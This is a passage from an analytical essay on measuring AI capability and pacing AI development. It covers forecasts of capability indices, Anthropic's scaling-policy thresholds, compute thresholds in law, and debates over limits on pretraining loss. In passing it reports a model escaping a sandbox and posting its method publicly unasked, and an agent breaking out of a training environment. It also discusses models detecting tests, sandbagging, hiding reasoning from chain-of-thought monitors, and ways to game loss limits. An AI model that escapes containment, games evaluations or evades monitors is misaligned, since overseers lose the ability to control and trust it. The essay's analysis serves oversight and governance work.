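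Testing several models in one trial would be quicker. According to the essay, most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a model costs little more. Researchers could randomly assign participants one of four models with widely spaced scores, or no model, and see whether uplift rises with the score. With 153 people, each of the five groups would have about 30 members, and at a 5% success rate only one or two people per group would finish. Researchers would have to measure how far people got instead. This is feasible because Active Site recorded 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher among people with models.

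METR has piloted a similar design for AI research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A trial this short can keep pace with new models, but this one measures help with legitimate research. A similar trial for biology or hacking would need its own harmless task, and researchers would have to show that the task resembles the dangerous one.

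### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Researchers have also written benchmarks for safety itself, such as truthfulness or resistance to harmful requests, but steady progress on these may not mean that models are getting safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and training computation, and found that many of the safety scores rose closely with capability. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model, which is what the paper's title refers to.

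A larger model may score higher on a truthfulness test because it knows more facts. It may also know more about weapons, so its safety score and the danger it poses can rise together. Vaccaro and colleagues cite the finding as a reason to measure what people can do with a model.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable model that misunderstands fewer instructions is safer in that respect. Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variation in safety scores unexplained by capability, and some of that may come from safety research. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measures nothing would have one too.

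A safety team needs to know whether a model is safer than others of equal capability. Suppose a model scores 78% on a safety benchmark where models of its capability usually score 70%. Its successor scores 85%, but models as capable as the successor usually score 86%. The score has risen by 7 points, but the first model was 8 points above the usual score for its capability and the successor is 1 point below. Someone who looked only at the rising score would conclude that the company's safety work was succeeding.

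For tests of dangerous abilities, a close correlation with general capability is an advantage. The Frontier Model Forum recommends general benchmarks that correlate strongly with performance in specialized fields, so that developers can infer from a low score that a model is probably weak in dangerous fields too. This inference is least reliable when a model has improved in one narrow field, and the Forum advises developers to have experts look for such cases.

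## Which safety decisions can use a trend without the link?

A trial that could connect scores to danger takes a year or more, and companies release several new models in that time. They have to decide what to test and protect anyway. The argument that a trend can help them goes like this:

- The danger from AI models broadly rises with their score.
- People can forecast the score at least some months ahead.
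- Protections take time to build.
- Therefore a company can use the trend to schedule its tests and protections, even if it doesn't know the score at which a danger begins.

This is an argument about when to prepare. Nothing follows from it about whether a particular model is safe.

### Does danger rise with the score?

A model that can do more tasks can generally do more of what an attacker needs, so danger should broadly rise with a capability index. Better behavior doesn't necessarily offset this. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as the best-aligned model it had released, meaning its behavior came closest to what the company intended. Yet Anthropic thought it probably posed the greatest risk from misaligned behavior, because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely. If a new model acts recklessly a fifth as often per task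 as the last one, but people give it ten times as many tasks and each incident does three times the damage, the total harm is six times as high.

A company deciding when to build safeguards needs to know how dangerous its models would be without them. That danger can rise with the score even if safeguards keep actual harm low.

Specialized models are a more serious exception. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences could be dangerous in biology yet score near zero on an index of programming and mathematics tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers that let models skip the full tests if they were trained with less than a certain amount of computation, but still require those tests for specialized models like this one.

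The argument also works badly for some metrics, such as pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, so a company that scheduled its tests by loss alone would have had no reason to test o3 more thoroughly than GPT-4o.

### How far ahead people can forecast

Recent forecasts of the index have been off by about half a year at most. Even Claude Fable 5.2's unusually high score came about five months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, so a company that had planned for every score to arrive six months early would have been ready. OpenAI's loss was much harder to forecast because it suddenly began to fall much faster in 2026.

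Developers have better information than outsiders because they can measure benchmark scores and perplexity while a model is still in training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun building dashboards that show these figures in real time.

Even so, a company can miss a change in its own pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

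### How long protections take

Forecasts are useful only for preparations that take longer than the warning a test can give. Preparation times vary a lot:

| Preparation | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks, to compare a model with an earlier one | Days |
| Tests of a specific obstacle, for a model close to a threshold | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| A laboratory trial with novices | More than a year |
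| Anthropic's stronger protections against weapons misuse | 20 months from its first policy to their activation |
| Security against the most capable states | Not yet possible |

The testing times come from the Frontier Model Forum. The last two rows come from Anthropic (2026), which cites the research organization RAND on security against states. (Anthropic didn't spend all of the 20 months on building the protections.)

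A trend is most useful for preparations that take between a few months and about two years, such as recruiting specialists, running a laboratory trial or writing harder tests before models saturate the current ones. A company doesn't need a trend to schedule benchmarks that take days, because it can run them on every model. Nobody can forecast scores well enough to time a security project that may take many years, so a company that will need such security should start now.

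### An invented example

Suppose the best model scores 174 and the top score rises by 14 points a year. Nobody knows the score at which a model could break into a power company's computers without help, but a safety team thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 175 to 215.

After one year, the score is 188, which is 13 points into the 40-point range, so the chance that models have reached the dangerous score is 13/40, or about 33%. After two years, the score is 202 and the chance is 27/40, or about 68%. If growth doubles to 28 points a year, the chance reaches 68% after one year instead of two.

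Suppose a colleague thinks the dangerous score could lie anywhere from 175 to 575. The same 13 points are then spread over a range of 400, so the one-year chance is only about 3%.

| Assumption about the dangerous score | Growth per year | Reached within one year | Reached within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score from 175 to 215 equally likely | 14 | 33% | 68% |
| Any score from 175 to 215 equally likely | 28 | 68% | 100% |
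| Any score from 175 to 575 equally likely | 14 | 3% | 7% |
| Any score from 175 to 575 equally likely | 28 | 7% | 14% |
| Any task length from 175 to 215 equally likely | 14 | 2% | 16% |

Statisticians call such an assumption a prior, because people make it before they see the evidence. Here the two priors lead to a tenfold difference in the one-year chance. The trend turns a belief about scores into a belief about dates, but it gives the team no reason to prefer one prior to the other.

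The last row of the table shows that "equally likely" also depends on the scale. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the 40 points from 175 to 215 are eight doublings, so the horizon is 256 times as long at 215 as at 175. The last doubling covers half of that range in hours. A team that considers every task length equally likely therefore expects the danger much later than a team that considers every score equally likely, even with the same endpoints.

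Some conclusions depend less on the prior. When growth doubles, the one-year chance roughly doubles with either range of scores, and it rises eightfold under the assumption about task lengths. A team can therefore treat a steeper trend as a reason to prepare faster, even if it doesn't believe the 33% figure.

To narrow the range, the team needs direct tests. Suppose that a year later it tests the model that scores 188 and finds that it clearly can't do the break-in. With the narrow range, the dangerous score must now lie between 188 and 215, and the chance of reaching it in the following year is 14/27, or 52%. With the wide range, the chance is still under 4%. The chance rises in the narrow case only because the team assumed an upper end of 215. If the model failed at the first of 30 steps, the team should probably raise that upper end, but if it failed only at the last step, the danger may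 be very close.

### When a protection is worth its cost

A protection is worth having for the coming year if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that models reach the dangerous score during the year, L is the expected loss if they do so without protection in place, r is the share of that loss the protection would prevent, and C is the protection's cost.

In the invented example, suppose the loss would be $2 billion and a protection would prevent 80% of it, or $1.6 billion. A protection that costs $100 million is worth having if the chance p is above 6.25%. That condition is met if p is 33% but not if it is 3%, so the team can't decide without knowing more about the dangerous score. A protection that costs $20 million is worth having if p is above 1.25%, which is true under every assumption in the table. The team can therefore base decisions about cheap protections on the trend alone, but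 it needs some knowledge of the link to decide on expensive ones.

Long preparation times strengthen the case for starting early. If a protection takes a year to build, the team has to look at the second year. By the end of that year, the chance has risen from 33% to 68%.

The rule justifies almost any protection when the possible loss is large enough. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a 0.1% chance of it would justify spending $8 billion on a protection that prevents 80% of the loss, and nobody can check whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.001%. But teams have limited budgets and staff, so they have to compare protections with each other and with better tests.

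Tests often do well in such a comparison. Suppose a $1 million test before each release would reliably detect the dangerous ability, and the team can switch on the $100 million protection at short notice. With the narrow range, the team would avoid spending the $100 million in about two years out of three. It would be a costly mistake for the team to skip the test and spend all its effort on refining its forecast of the index.

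### General measures as triggers

Developers have mostly used general measures to decide when to run fuller tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required full testing for dangerous abilities when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through it. A model could meet this standard by improving on automated tests by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computation, so using three times as much computation three times as efficiently increases it ninefold.

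The fourfold threshold only determined how much could change before Anthropic tested again. Nobody had shown that a fourfold increase makes a model dangerous. Comparing each model with the last fully tested one also kept small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If each release brings a 1.5-fold increase, the fourth release after a full test reaches about five times the tested model's level and triggers another full test.

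A trigger like this can give false reassurance, because the policy required no further testing of models that fell below it. Better post-training might give a model a dangerous skill that barely shows up in the automated tests. Anthropic therefore added another trigger, six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. It measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

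Scheduling safety reports by date works less well when progress speeds up, because models improve more between reports. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has called for a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. At 14 points a year, models gain up to 7 points between reports. If growth doubles, they could gain up to 14.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, other developers may set similar triggers and apply them no matter how far a model seems from being dangerous. The Forum acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict a model's real-world abilities from a benchmark gain, but it still considers a clear departure from the usual pattern informative. Even an unexpectedly low score can be a reason for more testing, because the model may be sandbagging or the test may be faulty.

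### Safety margins

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also dealt with the unknown link. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a dangerous level, it had to act as though the model had reached that level.

Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The dangerous level was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic could neither establish that the model had this ability nor rule it out, so it added filters for dangerous questions and answers and strengthened security against theft of the model. It later described such cases as a "zone of ambiguity", because its quick tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high.

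Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the costs of these protections had turned out to be reasonable. For more capable models, the old policy might have required protections that no company can build alone. Anthropic then rewrote the policy so that the most demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. A rule that treats every uncertain case as dangerous is much easier to keep when the protections cost little.

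The 2025 policy also used task length as a safety margin. It set a checkpoint well below its thresholds for automated AI research: the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks without help. A model below the checkpoint could not have reached the thresholds, and Anthropic aimed to have its stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

A checkpoint like this stops being useful once models pass it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview passed the eight-hour mark on every task in one set of its research tests and the 40-hour mark on two thirds of them. Anthropic expected models at this level to saturate the tests and did not use the results to decide whether the model had reached the threshold.

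### The index and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic started tracking the slope of its capability index, AECI, with this model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the relevant threshold at a model that could speed up AI research enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified the definition because readers found it unclear.

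Anthropic looked for a speed-up by fitting two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three recent models marked the break between the lines. That choice could therefore have decided whether a rule that reacted to any ratio above 2 was triggered, so an exact threshold would have implied more precision than the estimate had. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough for it.

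Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day did not think it was close to replacing researchers. It also argued that the steeper slope did not show that AI was doubling the pace of progress. Staff told interviewers that people had made the advances behind the jump without much help from AI. The slope also reflected work done with earlier models, so it could not be used to measure how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research. When Anthropic investigated early reports that the model had made major research contributions, some of the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported.

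Another reason was a survey in which technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought productivity would have to rise roughly 40-fold to double the pace of progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply a power of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress only 1.3 times. With a power of 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the power, which outsiders can't check.

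The slope was still a reason to investigate and keep watching. Anthropic did not know in April whether the faster pace would last. By November, METR had concluded that Anthropic's pace had about doubled.

Anthropic relied on direct tests for a different decision about the same model, limiting access to Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its computer security abilities. The model found previously unknown flaws in real software and often turned them into working attacks. In an outside test, it broke through a simulated company network, which would take an expert more than 10 hours and which no other leading model had done. It failed in a simulation of an industrial control system. Anthropic could not have learned from an AECI score which of these attacks the model could carry out.

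But direct tests also missed some reckless behavior in earlier versions of the model, which Anthropic was using internally before it understood how recklessly they sometimes behaved. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher running the test. The model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Such behavior appeared in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic's automated tests had struggled to imitate. A large jump in general ability can therefore be a good reason to limit a model's access to other systems before the tests have found anything wrong.

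### A threshold met by expectation

By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allowed the company to act on a forecast. The threshold for AI-driven research applied if Anthropic observed or expected progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. It also had to be plausible that automation accounted for much of the increase and that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

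On November 10, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner reports that the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

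A company has good reason to act on an expected speedup in AI progress before it can confirm one. Suppose AI doubles the pace of a company's research in January, the first resulting model is ready in July, and it takes three models, released two months apart, to establish a new slope in the capability trend. The company can't confirm the change until November, after ten months of faster research.

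Acting on expectation also avoids disputes over small numerical differences. In August, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the unredacted report that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the company had not yet reached the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, so a safety decision shouldn't depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

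However, outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a measurement. Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could keep its expectations low. Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving its forecasts to an outside reviewer and publishing them a year later, so that readers could compare them with what happened.

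As another improvement, the July policy mentions earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding protections. For example, a company could start keeping fuller records of its AI systems' work when its index rises 1.5 times as fast as before, and wait for stronger evidence before adopting expensive security measures. A mistake at the lower threshold would then have only minor consequences.

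### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have set thresholds based on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, which is even less directly related to harm than a test score. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets one at 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would pass the EU's threshold in about 12 days and California's in about 116.

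| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents |
| Further duties for large companies | None based on revenue | With revenue above $500 million a year, publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risk assessments |
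| Ways to correct the number | A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the number | A state department recommends updates to the definitions each year from 2027 |

Both laws use the number as a trigger, and neither forbids a company to train a larger model. If a harmless model reaches the threshold, the company has to do some extra testing and paperwork. Protection with such a small burden doesn't require much knowledge of the link. The EU law also covers models that are expected to reach the threshold, since a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching it or of learning that one will.

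EU lawmakers justified the threshold in the Act's preamble by describing training computation as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities, given the state of the art at the time. They expected to adjust the threshold later. Computation is also practical to use because developers can estimate it before training starts, it has no upper limit for models to reach, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test. Both laws count computation used to improve a model after pretraining, so the thresholds partly capture reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

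A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time because developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation each year. If training methods become three times as efficient annually, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations can be matched two years later with about 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models with a given dangerous ability.

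But computing power also gets cheaper, so more and more developers pass any fixed threshold. Lawmakers who want to cover only the leading companies would have to keep raising it. They can do that without knowing the link, because they only need to know how much computation those companies use. To lower the threshold to the right level for a particular danger, they would need to directly test models above and below it.

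## Can developers agree on a limit set by a score nobody can translate?

A limit can stop a company's main work while its competitors continue, so anyone who proposes one has to persuade rivals to stop at a certain number without being able to tell them what would happen past it. OpenAI tried this in November 2026, using pretraining loss as the number.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki began the essay of November 22 by publishing OpenAI's own losses. Pachocki acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Next, before anyone uses a model in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, developers would agree on how to test such models and look for flaws in their safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use).

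Developers would then set a limit by promising not to pass a certain level, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. After reaching it, they would agree on a new limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone, in the paragraph that Davidmanheim reprinted, is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a monitor, usually another model, reads it for signs of misbehavior.

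Pachocki ties the limits to monitoring because he expects monitoring to get harder. He thinks that as loss falls, today's main methods of auditing models will work less well, and models will more often recognize that someone is testing them.

His main reason for choosing loss is that surprising abilities come mostly from better compression, no matter how much of the research AI has done. If AI systems take over most of a company's research, staff numbers and working hours will no longer show how fast the company is progressing, but its newest model's loss still will. 凤凰网 also lists practical advantages. Loss covers a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate easily, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

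A limit at 0.70 would bind very soon. OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain fitted to the company's recent models, the loss would fall to 0.70 in about two and a half months. Developers might therefore have had only until about February 2027 to negotiate a limit at that level.

### Altman and Brockman's wider proposal

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a broader plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more able. Constantin adds that a developer would have to show it has enough safeguards before passing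 each limit. Altman and Brockman back perplexity as the shared measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

Altman and Brockman argue that without a shared rule, the more careful companies fall behind. OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a closed training environment, and they write that the pause hurt the company's competitive position. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

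### Whose loss?

To share a limit, developers need to measure their models on the same scale. On the day of Pachocki's essay, the researcher David Manheim objected that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token, so a naive comparison would make its models look much closer to any fixed limit than they are. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

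They are right about the tokenizer, since measuring loss per byte removes most of the problem. Choosing the test text is harder. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on the text Anthropic uses, so anyone applying a limit of 0.70 to the published figures would conclude that Anthropic crossed it before releasing its first model.

The companies would have to agree on a shared text, and any choice would favor some of them. A company that trains heavily on code, for example, would want the text to contain less code, to stay further from the limit. Manheim was partly complaining about this sort of bargaining. He thought people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave their competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

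Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that comparisons between companies can wait, because changes in loss within one company's models matter most at first. Limits could also be set within each company, for example by having each agree not to go more than 5% below its current loss. That avoids the dispute about texts but creates another, because it would freeze today's ranking. The leading company would like such a rule, while a company two years behind would have to stop long before it had models like those its competitors already sell.

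### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses too. He is eager to work on shared measures for pacing, the word both companies use for deliberately controlling how fast AI advances. He also thinks that loss tracks a model's ability much better than the total computation used to train it, because better methods have lately contributed more than bigger training runs. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made a similar case for loss.

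Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss. His simplest objection is that loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his example that a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, asked whether OpenAI really meant to allow all post-training. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could allow limits on post-training, but he hasn't said what those measurements are.

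Kaplan also argues that companies could easily manipulate the loss and that limiting it would push them toward heavier reinforcement learning, though people disagree about both objections.

### How to make a model look worse

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it. If a call center pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some will hang up on difficult callers, and the number of calls will no longer show how many people got help.

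Companies usually want their models to look better than they are, but under a limit on loss they would want a model with a worse loss and the same useful abilities. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in the text, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

A milder version would be enough to get around a limit of 0.70. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and its developer then trains it to give one rare symbol a probability of only one in a million each time it appears. If the symbol makes up one token in 500 of the test text, the loss on those tokens is 13.8, which raises the average by about 0.026, to 0.716. This puts the model on the permitted side of the limit. Its users would hardly notice the difference, and the developer could undo the change in post-training.

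That would be plain cheating. Kaplan's examples, which 凤凰网 reports, worry him because a company could drift into them without any intent to deceive:

- Training changes a model in small steps, and developers normally shrink the steps toward the end, which lowers the loss. A company could change how it does this and make up for it later.
- A developer could train the model on an additional objective alongside predicting the next token.
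- It could switch to another kind of training altogether, such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a rough version of a whole passage.
- It could simply let the format of the test text drift away from the format of its training data.

Kaplan thinks a company could do any of these without weakening its final model after reinforcement learning. Customers pay for the abilities that a capability index measures, not for a low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making the loss worse. To lower its index score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

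Manheim disagrees in part. He thinks the loss of a pretrained model is harder to manipulate than most other plausible metrics, although he accepts that a company could easily manipulate it by sabotaging the model on a particular dataset. His claim is easiest to defend for the usual kind of manipulation, which is making a model look better. A company can raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions, but it's hard to lower the loss on fresh text except by predicting text better. A limit, however, rewards a company for making its model look worse, and Kaplan seems to have the stronger case there, at least when a company wants to get around the rule.

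Auditors could make it harder for a developer to overstate a model's loss. They could choose the test text themselves after training has finished. They could also train the pretrained model briefly on ordinary text in the same format. If the loss quickly fell by 0.03, the reported value was probably too high. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who could run these checks. Without such checks, a limit on loss would depend on trusting developers to report it accurately.

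### More reinforcement learning

If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into the stage the limit doesn't cover. Kaplan expects them to take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and train them very heavily with reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into that stage.

Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and reward rules a model practices on. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training makes the model better at doing it, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan also compares four models that went through post-training together, and those with stronger pretraining behaved better. In an automated audit for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, Claude Haiku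 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests, so it may have behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested. The audit also compares models with different pretraining, while the prediction is about a company using much more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model.

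OpenAI has the opposite worry. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when told to. He responds that pretraining also improves the monitoring models. That helps a monitor judge what a model does, but even an excellent monitor can't read reasoning that the model never writes down. So a limit on pretraining could preserve written reasoning but weaken the monitors, and neither company has published data showing which effect is larger.

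Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's overall ability on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research. These measures cover what loss misses, but they make a vaguer rule, because Kaplan doesn't say what a company should do if the index reaches a worrying level while the monitoring tests still look good. None of them has a known danger level either. An index score is as hard to translate into real outcomes as a loss, although a test of whether a model can evade its monitors is much closer to something people fear.

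### Would half speed be enough?

Ivanov's study of open models gives a rough idea of what a limit on loss would do if companies agreed to one and nobody cheated. Scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller because companies would also move people and computing power from pretraining to the work they could still do.

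The table shows what this means for a 20-point gain on the index, using the trend of 13.3 points a year for open models.

| | Points a year | Time to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 13.3 | 18 months |
| Limit, Ivanov's low estimate (35%) | 4.7 | 52 months |
| Limit, central estimate (52%) | 6.9 | 35 months |
| Limit, high estimate (75%) | 10.0 | 24 months |

Ivanov doubts that the result transfers to the leading companies, especially if post-training and more computation at the time of use became the only ways to improve. The result could underestimate their progress, since they might find another large gain like the switch to reasoning models. It could also overestimate it, because some open models may have improved by learning from the output of stronger closed ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that Chinese companies would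 have weaker American models to learn from if the American companies slowed down. If the leading models all stopped at the same loss, this source of progress would shrink.

A limit that halves the speed of progress fails as a barrier. Pachocki wants developers to wait for better monitoring before they continue, but under a limit on loss alone they would still reach more capable models, only more slowly. The limit might still work as a way to gain time, and Ivanov points out that half speed could even be the right amount of slowdown.

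Whether the extra time is enough depends on how far away the danger is. Suppose a successor to chain-of-thought monitors takes 30 months to build. If a dangerous ability lies 20 points ahead, it arrives in 18 months without the limit and 35 months with it, so the limit gives developers enough time to finish the new monitors. If the ability lies only 10 points ahead, it arrives in 9 months without the limit and 17 months with it, both far too early. A company can therefore apply the limit without knowing how scores relate to real outcomes, but the value of the slowdown depends on that link.

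The limit could also create a backlog like the one that may explain OpenAI's fast progress in 2026. Lorica repeats Anthropic's warning that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Stein-Perlman adds that China, for example, could steal the accumulated methods, which could suddenly end the slowdown for everyone.

### Slowing research instead of models

For this reason, Stein-Perlman thinks restricting which models a company may create is a fundamentally bad way to pace AI. He would rather restrict the research. His first choice is a cap on the computing power that companies use for it, and his second is a delay before companies may use new models in their own research.

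*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how the cap would work. Companies would report how they divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and independent auditors would check the reports. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, and a cap would move much of that to customers and safety work. They estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think that is enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

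This cap differs from a limit on a single training run. Anthropic's recent figures have made that kind of limit look weaker. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in California's law. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this really bad news for international agreements that depend on finding large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, and that the damage depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. A limit on operations, like a limit on a score, therefore depends on how the measured quantity relates to real outcomes.

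A cap on research as a whole doesn't have this weakness to the same degree, since companies still need huge amounts of computing power for experiments. But a cap expressed as a share of computing power gets looser as companies buy more chips. Going from 64% to 15% cuts the computing power for capabilities research to less than a quarter of what it was. If the company's total computing power triples every year, capabilities research is back to its original amount after about 16 months.

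elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare caps with two kinds of delay. Under a lag of six months, a company may use only models at least six months old for AI research. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a chosen level of capability for that purpose. They consider caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag does more over the long term. A lag has another attraction, which is that it gets stricter by itself when progress speeds up. At 14 index points a year, a six-month lag keeps researchers 7 points behind the newest model. At 28 points a year, it keeps them 14 points behind.

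Anthropic has proposed a much milder limit, a wait of some days before a new model may help with capabilities research. At 14 points a year, scores rise about 0.4 points in ten days. Such a wait would hardly slow research, but it would give evaluators time to test the model. The company has also decided to postpone pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks, a delay that requires no score.

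| Rule | Needs a danger level? | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on loss | Yes | More reinforcement learning, or a deliberately worse loss |
| Limit on a capability index | Yes | Deliberately poor results, narrow models |
| Cap on research computing | No | Hidden chips, or capabilities research under another label |
| Lag before use in research | No | Use of new models on unmonitored chips |
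| Freeze on use in research | Yes | Use of new models on unmonitored chips |

Cheating is a problem for all of these rules. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a delay needs audited reports on computing power, since a company could otherwise run its newest model on unmonitored chips. In the web version of their cap proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors.

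With a cap or a lag, someone still has to judge how close the danger is to choose between 15% and 5%, or between one month and a year. But mistakes are less drastic than with a limit on loss. A lag that is a month too short reduces the safety margin by a month. A limit on loss that is slightly too permissive might not take effect until after the dangerous ability has appeared, and one that is slightly too strict stops pretraining at once. This is a good reason to prefer a cap or a lag while the link to real outcomes is unknown, provided that companies let auditors see what their chips are doing.

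### Choosing a level anyway

One way for developers who still want a limit on models to choose one is to pick a number that everyone can remember and check. An obvious candidate is 0.70, because Pachocki's forecast range begins there. Towns chose speed limits like 30 miles an hour without deriving them from physics, but they can count accidents and change the limit. Developers can't learn the right level from catastrophes. A round number could help rivals agree, but it gives them no reason to think that 0.71 is safe.

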